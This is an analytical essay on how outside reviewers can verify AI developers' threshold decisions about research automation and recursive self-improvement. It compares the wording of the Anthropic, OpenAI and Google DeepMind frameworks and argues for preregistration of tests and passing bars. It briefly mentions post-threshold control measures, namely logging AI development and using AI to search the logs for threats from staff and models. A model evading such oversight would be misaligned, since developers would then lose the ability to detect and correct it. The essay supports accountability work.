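# Verifying claims about AI research automation under frontier safety frameworks

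## What developers claim about AI research automation, and why outsiders cannot easily check it

AI research automation is the use of AI systems to do some or all of the work of building and improving AI systems. The companies that build the most capable models already practise it. *Technical primer*, published by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) in November 2026, describes agents (models that act on their own over many steps) that write and run code, repair research infrastructure and carry out experiments. In some projects they also propose and test ideas, though people still set the priorities and judge which results to pursue. If no human were needed anywhere in the process, the result would be recursive self-improvement, in which each generation of AI builds the next. Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, wrote in *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) that it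 was "not there yet", but that recursive self-improvement could arrive before most institutions were ready.

AISI warns that faster progress could outrun the ability to measure what models can do and to test safeguards, and the larger the share of the work that AI systems do, the more each generation shapes its successor. Several developers have therefore made research automation a trigger for further duties in their safety policies. Most of the facts needed to tell whether a developer has reached that trigger are held inside the company. Chan and Huamani (2026) noted in the Associated Press report *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that details about the technology and its risks have come primarily from the AI companies themselves.

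### The stages of AI research

There is no widely accepted breakdown of AI research into activities, but *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026) provides a rough, usable one. It reports on a July 2025 workshop that the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a policy institute at Georgetown University, held with people from AI companies, government, universities and civil society. The report lists six activities, taken from an earlier interview study: forming hypotheses, designing experiments, running them, analysing the results, communicating, and studying other people's work. The first two fall mostly to research scientists, while running and analysing experiments falls mostly to research engineers.

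Automation means something different at each stage of research. An agent that runs experiments must write the code, launch the job, notice if it crashes, and restart it. If it also analyzes the results, it must work out whether a surprising number is a discovery or a bug. Automating design means that the system chooses the comparison, the size of the test model and the controls. Automating the choice of ideas means that it decides which of many plausible experiments should get the company's limited computing power.

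Toner and colleagues also rank the work roughly from what looks easiest to automate to what looks hardest: software and hardware engineering, conducting experiments, ideation, and strategy and leadership. They knew of no benchmarks for the last two. This makes claims harder to check, because full automation requires both, and evidence about them may not appear until shortly before it happens. They use "automation" to mean any use of AI that speeds up the research, and they do not cleanly separate a tool that helps a researcher from a system that replaces one, so a company that announces it has automated much of its research could mean either.

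### Thresholds as if-then commitments

A frontier safety framework is a developer's published policy for its most capable models. The developer promises to take on further safety duties, such as stronger security or additional safeguards, if a model reaches a stated level of capability or effect, called a threshold. One threshold in Anthropic's framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, concerns AI doubling the pace at which AI capabilities improve.

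Before the "then" applies, the developer has to judge whether the "if" condition holds. This recorded judgement is the threshold decision. The same company therefore writes the condition, runs the tests, interprets the results and bears the consequences of a positive finding. It can also change the condition. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026), one of the periodic assessments of its models' risks that its own policy requires, lists an updated threshold for automating AI research among the changes since the previous report.

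### What a model can do, what it does, and how fast AI improves

Developers make three kinds of claim about automation, and it is easy to run them together.

A capability claim is about what a model can do under test conditions. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) make such claims about public models in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, and add that these capabilities are getting harder to measure. They work at METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that evaluates AI models.

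A workload claim is about how much of the company's own work the model does. For example, Anthropic claimed that AI systems completed 26 percent of its internal AI research and development in August 2026 with only high-level supervision. GovAI's *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?* repeats this figure.

A pace claim is about whether AI progress has sped up, and usually why. METR estimated in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before.

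Suppose a researcher spends half of an eight-hour day coding, and a new model makes the coding eight times faster. The four hours of coding now take half an hour, so the day's work takes four and a half hours and the researcher is about 1.8 times as fast. Even if coding took no time, the researcher would be only twice as fast. At this company, the capability claim (the model codes well) and the workload claim (it writes nearly all the code) are both true, but a claim that progress has doubled is false. Before the company used the model on its codebase, only the capability claim was true. A reader commenting on METR researcher Thomas Kwa's estimate of how much AI speeds up Anthropic's researchers described the same pattern in product work, where easier coding made it possible to test more ideas but good ones turned up about as often as before.

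In August 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude wrote a "large majority" of the code merged into its production codebases and that AI assistance made its research significantly faster, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026). But the company did not believe that its research was moving twice as fast as it would without AI.

Doubling the pace of AI progress may require much more than doubling researchers' productivity. AI capabilities grow through more computing power for training and better algorithms, as Cotra (2026) notes in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. If only the algorithms improve faster, their rate of improvement has to more than double before overall progress doubles; Cotra works with a factor of two to three. Finding better algorithms takes both researchers' labour and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally,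 so that output grows with the square root of each, labour must rise by the square of that factor, or four to nine times. Ideas also get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, which brings Cotra's guess to about ten. Cotra calls the guess very uncertain, and it relies on a very simple model. But on the same assumptions, a company whose researchers had become three times as productive would still be well short of doubling its progress, so a large productivity gain is weak evidence of how much progress has sped up.

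Verifying a claim that AI has sped up research also requires establishing the cause, since progress can speed up because a company buys more chips or hires better people. Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR's team was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration it saw at Anthropic. The team tentatively attributed about 80 percent of the current acceleration to AI assistance, though other factors probably played the larger part in late 2025.

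### Not crossed, crossed, cannot rule out

A developer that decides a threshold is "not crossed" is claiming that the further duties do not yet apply. If the developer is wrong, its models keep working inside the company without the protections it promised for models past the threshold, and nobody outside gets the warning. One contested example is Anthropic's August 2026 decision. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but considered it plausible that those models had already crossed the early warning threshold.

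I think wrongly declaring a threshold crossed does less harm than the opposite error, if only because a company can undo it more easily. But the developer still pays for safeguards it did not need, governments and rivals react to an acceleration that is not happening, and fewer people believe the next warning. According to ai-monitor's *#waskannschonpassieren* (2026), a German blog post on a letter from AISI to the British prime minister, OpenAI has declared a threshold crossed, rating its model GPT-6.2 Astra "High" for AI self-improvement.

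Anthropic declared the threshold "crossed" on 10 November 2026, in an amendment to the prospectus for its stock offering. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, quotes the company's explanation that it decided "based on what we expect from future models" and not on what it had observed from current ones. One day earlier, in the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 (the document that accompanies a new model and describes its tests), Anthropic had written that it did not consider this model to have met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". Zinner points out that both statements can be true, because the system card concerns a single model and the prospectus concerns the direction of the company's research.

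That hedge comes close to the remaining option, "cannot rule out", which describes the evidence more than the model. Claiming this is a mistake when the developer could have obtained evidence that would have settled the matter. How much the mistake matters depends on whether duties follow. If the developer applies them as a precaution, the result is at most some unnecessary caution. If it does not, it keeps all the freedom it would have under "not crossed" without having to prove anything.

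A decision can also be right but badly supported, and a reviewer who checks only whether it was right will miss this. METR (2026), in its review of Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report, agreed that the risk of catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 automating research was very low, but found the evidence in the report inadequate to establish this. The reviewers would probably have disagreed based on that evidence alone. Later information, including METR's own tests, persuaded them.

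### Incentives in both directions

Companies have reasons to understate automation. A company that decides it has crossed a threshold takes on duties that require money and time, while rivals with looser policies do not.

The reasons to overstate it are about as strong. Toner and colleagues observe that companies may share information selectively to support a narrative that attracts investment. Anthropic published its June account of how much of its code Claude writes as it prepared to go public at a valuation of almost $1 trillion, Fortune (2026) reported. In the same days, Anthropic also urged an industrywide pause. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) interprets the core business plan that the company put to investors as "closing the loop", that is, recursive self-improvement. Investors in that plan would like to hear that the loop is closing, as presumably would customers who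 want the strongest model and researchers choosing where to work. Ethan Mollick of the Wharton School, quoted in *RSI Is the New AGI*, found in Anthropic's framing "some marketing, and a lot of very sincere beliefs".

None of this makes a particular claim false, but it makes bias harder to correct for. Developers have reasons both to overstate and to understate how much research they have automated, and an outsider cannot tell which are stronger in a given month, so the outsider doesn't know in which direction to discount a claim. The November prospectus, for example, can be read as an admission against interest or as a selling point.

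In addition to both motives, developers want secrecy, which hides evidence regardless of what it shows. Anthropic told METR that its redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". It is reasonable for a company to want this, and arguably for the public to want it too, but readers still can't see the evidence.

### Why more data may not end the argument

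An outsider who tests only released models may miss the acceleration altogether. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, concedes that one could argue from the public models alone that progress jumped once, with the Mythos model, and otherwise continued at its old rate. Including Anthropic's internal models raises the estimated rate to about 1.9 times the earlier one.

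Invited evaluators see more than other outsiders, but the developer sets the terms of their access. For its evaluation of Claude Mythos 5.1, METR (2026) relied primarily on what Anthropic supplied: scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with one member of staff. METR ran a small number of its own tests over ten business days, and Anthropic could review and edit the summary before METR approved it. In a much deeper assessment in the autumn, the team spent eleven weeks reviewing internal performance data, training compute, staffing figures and staff surveys, and interviewed roughly 15 employees. Even so, METR lacked unrestricted access to internal systems and unreleased models, and Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative. The public is left with an estimate that ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the old pace, depending on the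 benchmark analysis, and drops to 1.4 when the comparison includes models from other companies.

The CSET workshop suggests that even full disclosure might not settle the debate over AI research automation. Toner and colleagues found that participants with strong views split into two camps, one expecting rapid progress towards systems far beyond human ability, the other expecting slower progress and then a plateau. Each camp could reconcile contrary evidence with its view. When models struggled to operate a mouse and keyboard, the slow camp could see a lack of general intelligence, while the fast camp could blame clumsy software that would soon improve. When the share of automated tasks rose, the fast camp could see automation speeding up further automation. The slow camp could answer that those tasks were the easiest to describe and grade, so quick progress on them only meant reaching the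 next bottleneck sooner. As long as no bottleneck has appeared, nobody can say whether one lies ahead. Toner and colleagues conclude that new data may not be enough to resolve the dispute, though they still want much more of it collected.

This disagreement does not necessarily prevent a check on a threshold decision. Whether progress doubled over the past year is a narrower question than whether it will explode, and people in both camps could accept the same answer to it. The disagreement matters more when a developer bases its decision on models it expects to build, as Anthropic did in November, because a forecast depends on assumptions the camps dispute.

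### Reproduction, replication and audit

Outside reviewers, meaning people or bodies independent of the developer, can check a threshold decision in three ways. Reproduction means getting the reported result again with the original artifacts (the code, data, task set, transcripts and instructions). Replication means getting a consistent result with independently built tasks or tools. Auditing means examining the records and procedures behind a claim to check whether they are genuine, complete and sufficient to support it.

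Reviewers can check capability claims by reproduction and replication, since anyone with the model and the tasks can run the test again. Workload claims need an audit because they concern past events that nobody can rerun, such as who wrote last quarter's code. Pace claims need a mixture of these methods. A reviewer can recompute a trend from test scores or build a rival index from other tests, but much of the evidence about what caused the trend is in internal records.

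The methods catch different faults. In the staff survey behind the February Risk Report, METR noticed that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as negative. A new survey would not have exposed this error. But an audit can find every record in order and still miss that the test measured the wrong thing.

A reviewer facing a threshold decision has these questions to answer, roughly in this order:

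1. What must be true for the model or company to count as over the threshold, under the version of the policy in force that day? Does the decision concern one model or the company's overall rate of progress?
2. Did the developer fix the test and the passing bar before it knew the results?
3. What can the model do when the developer makes a serious effort to get its best performance?
4. Do staff surveys and productivity experiments give good reason to think that it speeds up the people who use it?
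5. Who did the research, going by the logs, code changes and approvals?
6. Has AI progress sped up, and would it have done so without automation?
7. Can anyone outside the company rerun the evidence and get the same answer?
8. What did the developer withhold from the reviewer or from the public, and could it change the verdict?
9. Does the evidence support the decision that the developer took, or one of the other two?

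## Turning a threshold's wording into statements that can be checked

A reviewer can test a threshold decision only if the threshold is a claim that could turn out false. Most published thresholds are not written that way. It helps to identify six things in each one: what is measured, what baseline it is compared with, how far above the baseline counts, how long progress must stay there, who decides whether the threshold has been met, and what happens if it has. If the developer has left any of these unspecified, the reviewer should record the gap and ask the developer to fill it, because otherwise the developer can fill it after seeing the results.

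### Anthropic: substitution or acceleration

The current version of Anthropic's policy, *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), is effective 8 July. Its automation threshold is met if Anthropic determines that either of two conditions holds. The substitution condition is that Anthropic's models could fully replace all its research scientists and research engineers at competitive cost, meaning within a factor of five. The acceleration condition is that AI progress has sped up dramatically for reasons probably related to automation.

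The substitution condition concerns what models can do, so it could be met without Anthropic replacing anyone. If the research staff cost a billion dollars a year, models that could do all their work for up to five billion would qualify. The condition is hard to meet because it covers the entire staff. A model that could do everything except decide which research to pursue would not qualify. Nobody currently seems to dispute that the condition is unmet. In its evaluation of Claude Mythos 5.2, METR (2026) was uncertain but thought it unlikely that the model could fully automate AI research. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the previous model, Mythos 5.1, placed that model well below the company's human researchers and engineers.

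Anthropic defines acceleration in two parts. First, it must "observe or expect" progress in aggregate AI capabilities at double the rate of two baselines. One is the rate it would expect without significant AI contributions to research. The other is the fastest progress it has observed without such contributions over at least three model generations. Second, it must be plausible that automation, rather than hiring, computing power or a general rise in productivity, accounts for a substantial part of the doubling, so that still greater acceleration seems likely if the trend continues.

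Several items here are blank or incomplete. Anthropic names no index of aggregate capabilities. The three-generation minimum applies to the historical baseline but not to the new, faster rate, so it is unclear whether a single quarter of faster progress would count. Nobody can observe how fast AI would be improving today without AI assistance. The historical baseline is easier to look up, but someone first has to decide when AI contributions became "significant".

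The standard of proof for the cause is also unclear. Anthropic writes in its short statement of the condition that the reasons for the acceleration "likely" relate to automation, but in the detailed statement that this is "plausible". An explanation with a one-in-four chance of being right is plausible but not likely, so the same evidence could meet the detailed version of the condition but not the short one.

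Anthropic also doesn't explain how sure it must be that the rate has doubled. This mattered in August, when the public Risk Report put the acceleration below a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version gave a central estimate just under two, which the company thought more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated that one leading indicator in the private report implied 1.97. If the threshold is crossed only when the best estimate reaches two, Anthropic had not crossed it, but if it is crossed once Anthropic can't rule out a factor of two, it had.

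### Who decides, and what follows

Anthropic's experts draft the Risk Report, which must discuss whether the company believes it has crossed the threshold. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee responsible for implementing the policy, then approve the report. The officer also makes the judgement calls on what the policy means, and both propose changes to it, which the board approves. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* welcomed the Risk Reports as a gain in transparency but noted that they still rely largely on self-reporting. The threshold depends on what "we determine", so read literally, it is not met until Anthropic says so. A reviewer should therefore check separately whether Anthropic has made a determination and whether the facts support one.

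Once Anthropic crosses the threshold, it plans to carry out ambitious security research and systematically test its models' alignment. It also plans to log all critical AI development and use AI to search the logs for threats from staff and models. It wants its internal teams to be better than the participants in its bug bounty programmes at finding ways around its safeguards. It recommends stronger measures, such as security against the most capable states, for the whole industry, but does not commit to following them alone.

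Anthropic also commits to delaying development as needed if it has developed or will imminently develop a "highly capable" model and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon do the same. The delay would last until Anthropic can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained.

It is hard to tell whether this commitment now applies. Anthropic calls a model highly capable if the company concludes that *the model* crosses the automation threshold. But acceleration is a property of a series of models, and the November declaration was based on future ones. The word "imminently" may allow those future models to count. The term "highly capable" also partly determines when outside review becomes compulsory, so a reviewer should ask Anthropic which models, if any, it now considers highly capable.

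### What a doubled rate means

To illustrate a doubled rate, Anthropic starts with a year in which training compute grows threefold and algorithms become three times as efficient, for a 9-fold "effective scaleup". At double that rate, developers achieve a 9-fold gain every six months, which compounds to 9 × 9 = 81-fold in a year.

Doubling the bar from 9-fold to 18-fold growth in a year would require growth only about 1.3 times as fast, since log 18 / log 9 ≈ 1.3.

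Suppose computing power keeps growing threefold. Algorithms then have to supply the remaining factor of 81 / 3 = 27, where they used to supply 3. Because 27 is 3 × 3 × 3, three years of algorithmic progress must fit into one. More generally, if computing power accounts for a share *s* of ordinary progress on a logarithmic scale, algorithmic progress must speed up by a factor of

(2 − *s*) / (1 − *s*).

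The factor is 3 when *s* is one half, as in Anthropic's example, and 2.5 when *s* is one third. These values match the range of roughly 2.5 to 3 that Cotra considers reasonable.

The same total can arise in different ways. If computing power and algorithmic efficiency each grow ninefold in a year, the scaleup is again 81, but algorithmic progress has only doubled in pace. If computing power grows 27-fold and algorithmic efficiency threefold as before, the scaleup is still 81 and overall progress has still doubled, but automation has added nothing, so the threshold has not been crossed. A reviewer therefore cannot apply the acceleration condition without knowing how fast the developer's computing power grew, which companies usually keep confidential.

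### OpenAI: High and Critical

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has two levels for AI self-improvement. A model is High if its effect is equivalent to giving every OpenAI researcher a very good mid-career research engineer as an assistant, relative to how those researchers worked in 2024. The definition has a clear baseline year but sets no duration. The comparison is also hypothetical, since OpenAI did not hire an engineer for each researcher and measure the difference.

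By a rough calculation, this falls far short of Anthropic's bar, which is a doubling of the rate of progress. Suppose the assistant doubles the labour behind each researcher, and that labour and computing power for experiments matter equally, as in Cotra's simple model. Algorithmic progress then speeds up by a factor of the square root of two, or about 1.4. If algorithms supply half of all progress, the overall pace rises by about 20 percent. These assumptions could easily be off, but a model could clearly be High long before it met Anthropic's bar.

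OpenAI's Critical level stands for fully automated AI research. A model reaches it either by being a superhuman research-scientist agent or by causing a generational improvement, such as the step from OpenAI's o1 model to o3, in a fifth of the time that equivalent progress took in 2024, with that pace sustained for several months. At this level, OpenAI is to halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards.

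OpenAI does not give a number for "several months." If it means seven, then at five times the ordinary pace OpenAI would make 7 × 5 = 35 months of progress, or almost three years' worth, before the indicator was met. At four weeks per generation, which is OpenAI's own example of the faster pace, seven months would produce about seven generations of models, each presumably helping to build the next. Even three months would allow fifteen months of progress. This indicator comes too late if the threshold is meant to stop development before it runs out of control.

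OpenAI addresses this by labelling the measure of pace a lagging indicator and the superhuman agent a leading one, so the agent should trigger the halt first. But OpenAI does not state on which tasks the agent must be superhuman, by how much, or at what cost. A model might outperform every human at running experiments but still choose poor ones, and OpenAI would decide whether it counts. Outsiders are therefore least able to check the indicator that should give early warning. The measure of pace also leaves room for judgement, since a company decides what to call a new generation.

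### Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI

The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework has separate levels for acceleration and automation. A model reaches the acceleration level when its use has made AI progress substantially faster than historical rates, and the automation level when it can fully automate the work of any team of Google researchers focused on improving AI, at roughly comparable cost. "Any team" could mean at least one team or every team, which is a much higher bar. Google DeepMind also doesn't specify how much faster counts as "substantially" faster, or which period the historical rates cover.

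Google DeepMind sets alert thresholds, which are test results below a capability level that warn the company to prepare before a model reaches that level. An alert threshold is much easier to check than the level itself because it refers to a score. Anthropic has no equivalent for automation, although it says in version 3.4 of its framework that earlier or easier-to-measure thresholds may be sensible.

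Meta's February 2025 framework covered cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons, and xAI's August 2025 framework covered malicious use and loss of control. Neither had a threshold for automating AI research, so those versions leave no such threshold decision to review, however much AI research the companies' models do.

The three thresholds that concern the pace of progress compare as follows.

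| | Anthropic, acceleration (July 2026) | OpenAI, Critical by pace (April 2025) | Google DeepMind, acceleration (September 2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantity | Aggregate AI capabilities; no index named | Time taken by a generational improvement | AI progress; no measure named |
| Baseline | Expected rate without AI help, and fastest past rate without it | Equivalent progress in 2024 | Historical rates, undated |
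| Bar | Twice both rates | Five times as fast | "Substantially" faster |
| Duration | None for the new rate | "Several months" | None |
| Decider | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | OpenAI's leadership, with advice from an internal safety group | Internal governance bodies |
| Consequence | Planned security, logging and testing; delay if clearly ahead of competitors | Halt until adequate safeguards are specified | Stronger security for the model |

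### How Anthropic's wording changed

Anthropic first added a threshold for AI research in October 2024. In March 2025 it split this into two levels, one for fully automating entry-level research work (AI R&D-4) and one for dramatically accelerating AI progress. Anthropic (2026) announced on 10 February that Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross the AI R&D-4 threshold. It added that confidently ruling this out was becoming increasingly difficult and required "assessments that are more subjective than we would like".

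Two weeks later, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) replaced the whole policy. The versions that followed in April and July omit the entry-level bar and count only the replacement of the entire research staff as substitution. The old bar carried a duty to set out the risks from misaligned models, and a separate threshold for sabotage carries a very similar one. But Anthropic's "not crossed" in February and its "not crossed" in August refer to different thresholds, so the company could have passed the February bar by the summer without having to report it as a crossing.

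The measure of acceleration also changed. In version 3.0, AI had to "compress two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year". Readers pointed out that this could refer to AI progress or to researchers' productivity. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026), effective 2 April, specified progress and replaced the fixed years with the rate Anthropic would expect without significant AI contributions. Anthropic presented the edits as mostly clarification, but acknowledged "some substantive changes" to this threshold in its changelog.

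In July, version 3.4 added the second baseline, the fastest extended progress of the past. It also required that continuing the trend seem likely to lead to greater acceleration, whereas the previous wording said only that it "could lead" to it. Anthropic explained that it did not want to count progress that was constant or slowing, even if it was dramatically faster than it would have been without AI, because the threshold is meant to capture the onset of recursive self-improvement and steady progress may not accelerate.

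A hypothetical example shows how much the choice of version matters. Suppose capabilities rose by an average of 8 points a year on some index between 2018 and 2024, and by 12 points a year in the fastest period before AI helped much. They are still rising by 12 points a year, but without AI they would be rising by only 6, because researchers have used up the easy ideas.

- Under version 3.0, read as a claim about progress, the bar is 16 and progress has not doubled.
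- Under version 3.1 the bar is 12, and it has.
- Under version 3.4 the rate must reach both 12 and 24, and again it has not.

The models are the same in all of these verdicts. The July wording is stricter than the April wording in every case, since it keeps the old comparison, adds another and requires more confidence about the future. It took effect on 8 July, and METR's review of the August Risk Report considered the models as of 15 July. Anthropic's reason for the change is serious, but the company changed the threshold a week before the date used for its own assessment, so a reviewer who writes only that Anthropic "had not crossed its threshold" omits information the reader needs. The citation should give the version number and effective date and, if the revision is recent, the verdict under the earlier wording.

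### The decisions so far

Anthropic and OpenAI have each declared a threshold crossed in 2026, but under very different definitions.

| Subject of the decision | Decision | Threshold applied |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 (10 February) | Not crossed, though hard to rule out | Anthropic's entry-level threshold, version 2.2 |
| Anthropic's models as of 15 July (August Risk Report) | Not crossed; acceleration below a factor of two | Anthropic, version 3.4 |
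| Claude Mythos 5.1 (1 September) | Risk low; acceleration in line with current trends | Anthropic, version 3.4 |
| Claude Mythos 5.2 (9 November) | Not met, "though this assessment is uncertain" | Anthropic, version 3.4 |
| Anthropic's overall rate of progress (10 November) | Met, on expectations for future models | Anthropic, version 3.4, acceleration |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | High for AI self-improvement, according to ai-monitor | OpenAI, Preparedness Framework |

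Anthropic's most recent decision came in the third version of its prospectus. In the first version, on 26 October, the company warned that it might not notice a significant acceleration until after it had occurred. On 2 November it added that this had already happened, and on 10 November that it had met the threshold. As Zinner points out, Anthropic has not said which future models it means, or how much acceleration it expects from them and when. It was still "evaluating the implications" of its decision.

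Anthropic's policy allowed it to decide this way, since it had included the words "observe or expect" since at least April. The wording makes sense because test scores appear only after the research that produced them, so a company that waits for scores to show a doubling will always act late. But a forecast gives outsiders less to examine than a measurement does.

Four days before the announcement, Cotra had concluded from METR's assessment and the policy's text that the threshold had already been crossed. METR's doubling compares the year to October 2026 with the twelve months before. This is strong evidence of a change of pace, but it isn't quite the comparison in the policy, which requires that the earlier year represent Anthropic's fastest progress over at least three generations and that AI had not yet contributed significantly to it. Whether the earlier year meets either condition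 is open to argument. Zinner reports that most of the relevant researchers at METR and at Anthropic leaned towards "not crossed" on the August decision, even though METR thought a crossing plausible.

### Could any result prove the developer wrong?

Claims about a threshold worded this loosely are hard to falsify. If an index showed Anthropic's capabilities improving 2.3 times as fast as before, the company could still decide that it had not crossed the threshold, because an earlier stretch was faster, because computing power explains the rise, or because the trend seems unlikely to continue. If the index showed 1.6, the company could decide that it had crossed, because it expects to reach 2 soon. Each of these reasons might be correct and sincere, but the company could choose among them after seeing the result. Anthropic concedes in its changelog that the threshold "has proven difficult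 to operationalize".

In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz expects developers to use this freedom when a model technically crosses a threshold but seems harmless, by changing the threshold or finding some other way to ignore the event. Mowshowitz also expects a developer with an obviously risky model to act as if it had crossed the threshold, even where the rules did not strictly apply. If that is right, the wording is a poor guide to what a developer will do, and outsiders have to rely on the judgement of the developer's leaders.

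Anthropic has defended flexible evaluations since 2024, when it stopped relying on tests specified in advance. It argued that predefined tests can miss emerging risks or be too conservative, and that its most accurate tests changed too often for the board to approve each one beforehand. Its first year under the original policy gives this argument some support. The company had replaced the placeholder tasks named in the policy with ones it considered better, and then had to report that this may have violated the policy's wording. It had also promised a sixfold safety buffer between its tests and the danger point, but could not establish that buffer with the science of the time. GovAI makes a related point about version 3.0, arguing that it is better to be honest about constraints than to make commitments that a company will not follow.

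This is a good argument for letting a developer replace a stale benchmark, but not for leaving the other items open. Anthropic could name the generations that form its historical baseline and the date from which it considers AI contributions significant, because both lie in the past and new tests won't change them. It could also decide whether "plausible" means a one-in-four chance or a better-than-even one. Settling these points would remove most of the easy ways to avoid an unwelcome result, and Anthropic would lose little flexibility.

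With those blanks filled, a reviewer could restate the acceleration condition of version 3.4 as five claims, and look for evidence against each:

1. Between two stated dates, capabilities on a named index rose at a rate *r*.
2. In the fastest stretch of at least three generations before a stated date, they rose at a rate *h*, and *r* is at least 2*h*.
3. Without significant AI contributions they would now be rising at a rate *c*, estimated by a stated method, and *r* is at least 2*c*.
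4. With at least a stated probability, automation caused a stated share of the difference.
5. If the trend continues, *r* will probably rise further.

Claims 1 and 2 can be checked against records. Claims 3 and 4 depend on a model of how research works, so two careful reviewers may disagree about them, but they will be able to see which assumption they disagree on. For a decision based on expectation, like the one in November, the developer would replace claim 1 with a forecast that *r* will reach a certain value by a certain date, which could be checked on that date. If the developer did not want competitors to see the number, it could give it privately to a reviewer in advance.

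## Fixing the test and the bar before the result is known

Even when a threshold's wording is settled, a developer that runs twenty tests can decide afterwards which of them mattered. Researchers in medicine, psychology and economics face the same temptation, and they address it with preregistration. Before anyone knows the results, they write down what they will measure and how they will judge it, and file the text somewhere that records the date.

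Suppose a trial of a drug that does nothing measures fourteen outcomes, each with a 5 percent chance of showing a benefit by luck. If the outcomes are independent, the chance that at least one shows a benefit is 1 − 0.95¹⁴, or about 51 percent. An investigator who chooses the main outcome after seeing the results can therefore report the drug as effective about half the time without falsifying anything.

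### What a plan has to contain

A preregistration starts with a question that could be answered either way. The researcher then chooses one primary measure, whose result will settle the question. The study can have other measures, but they cannot replace the primary one. The researcher then specifies how many patients or tasks to sample, how to pick them, and when to stop collecting.

The analysis plan must cover even routine details such as how to treat missing data. Suppose a model succeeds on 28 of 40 tasks and four of the other runs crash. Its score is 70 percent if the crashes count as failures and 78 percent if they are excluded, so that choice determines whether the model clears a 75 percent bar.

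The decision rule assigns a conclusion to each possible result, and a timestamp from a registry that the researcher cannot edit shows that the plan was set before the result was known. Studies rarely go entirely to plan, so researchers can depart from it, but they report each change with its date and reason and, where they can, also give the result under the original plan.

### The record in medicine, psychology and economics

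The starkest figures come from Kaplan and Irvin (2015), *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased*, which covers 55 large trials of drugs and supplements for cardiovascular disease funded by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 (57 percent) showed a significant benefit on the primary outcome, compared with 2 of the 25 (8 percent) published later. All of the later trials, but none of the earlier ones, had registered on ClinicalTrials.gov, the US government's public registry, before publication. Twelve of the later trials found a significant benefit on some other cardiovascular measure, so about half could have reported a success if their investigators had been free to choose the primary outcome after seeing the results.

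But the registered trials in this sample are exactly the later ones, so anything else that changed around 2000 could also explain the drop. Kaplan and Irvin found no sign that the later trials compared their drugs with stronger treatments, since 60 percent of the earlier trials and 64 percent of the later ones used a placebo. They could not rule out better routine heart care, which leaves less for a new treatment to add, or the institute's closer involvement in the later trials, and they decline to call the link causal. Their table also shows that 12 of the 25 registered trials began before the 1997 law that created the registry, so the investigators cannot have registered those trials there at the outset. They may still have registered them before seeing any results, but registration "before publication" does not guarantee that.

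Psychology has a stricter version, the Registered Report, in which a journal reviews the plan and decides whether to publish before the results exist. *An Excess of Positive Results* (Scheel, Schijen and Lakens, 2021) compared the first hypothesis in each of 71 Registered Reports with the first in each of 152 ordinary papers. The data supported the hypothesis in 44 percent of the Registered Reports and 96 percent of the ordinary papers. *Registered Reports*, an article recommending the format, presents it as a partial answer to the lack of incentives for repeating earlier studies or reporting negative results. The format may well attract studies that are more likely to produce negative results, which could explain part of the gap. The comparison also doesn't separate two effects of the format, which discourages researchers from massaging their results and stops journals from rejecting disappointing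 ones. Both effects matter for a threshold decision, because a developer can reinterpret an unwelcome result or shelve it.

The evidence from economics avoids the before-and-after problem because it compares studies from the same years. In *Do Preregistration and Preanalysis Plans Reduce p-Hacking and Publication Bias?*, Brodeur, Cook and colleagues (2024) examined 15,992 test statistics from randomised trials in 15 leading journals for signs of p-hacking, which means adjusting an analysis until the result is statistically significant. They found that preregistration alone made no meaningful difference, but studies with a complete analysis plan were significantly less p-hacked. Many of the other registrations were too vague to constrain the researchers. The plans may not explain the whole difference, since careful economists may be more likely both to write full plans and to resist p-hacking.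 Still, a developer's promise to "evaluate models for research automation" looks much like the vague registrations that made no difference.

A detailed plan also needs someone to compare it with the final report. *COMPare* (Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues, 2019) did this for all 67 trials that five leading medical journals published over six weeks in 2015. It checked each paper against the protocol or registry entry from before the trial began, looking for outcome switching, in which authors drop, demote or add outcomes without saying so. The papers correctly reported 76 percent of the planned primary outcomes and 55 percent of the secondary ones. They also contained 365 undeclared new outcomes, more than five per trial. All five journals had endorsed a reporting standard that requires authors to declare such changes. The team sent a correction letter about each of the 58 trials that broke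 the standard, and the journals published 23 of the letters. The *New England Journal of Medicine* and *JAMA* rejected every letter they received.

Goldacre and colleagues took between one and seven hours to check each trial. A reviewer can easily spend that long on a threshold decision, provided the plan exists and the developer hands it over.

### A worked example

A drug trial with too few patients usually finds no effect, which hurts the company selling the drug. A capability test with too few tasks is also inconclusive, but this helps a developer that would like to treat a lack of proof that the threshold was crossed as "not crossed". The plan should therefore require positive evidence for "not crossed" and classify weak evidence as "cannot rule out".

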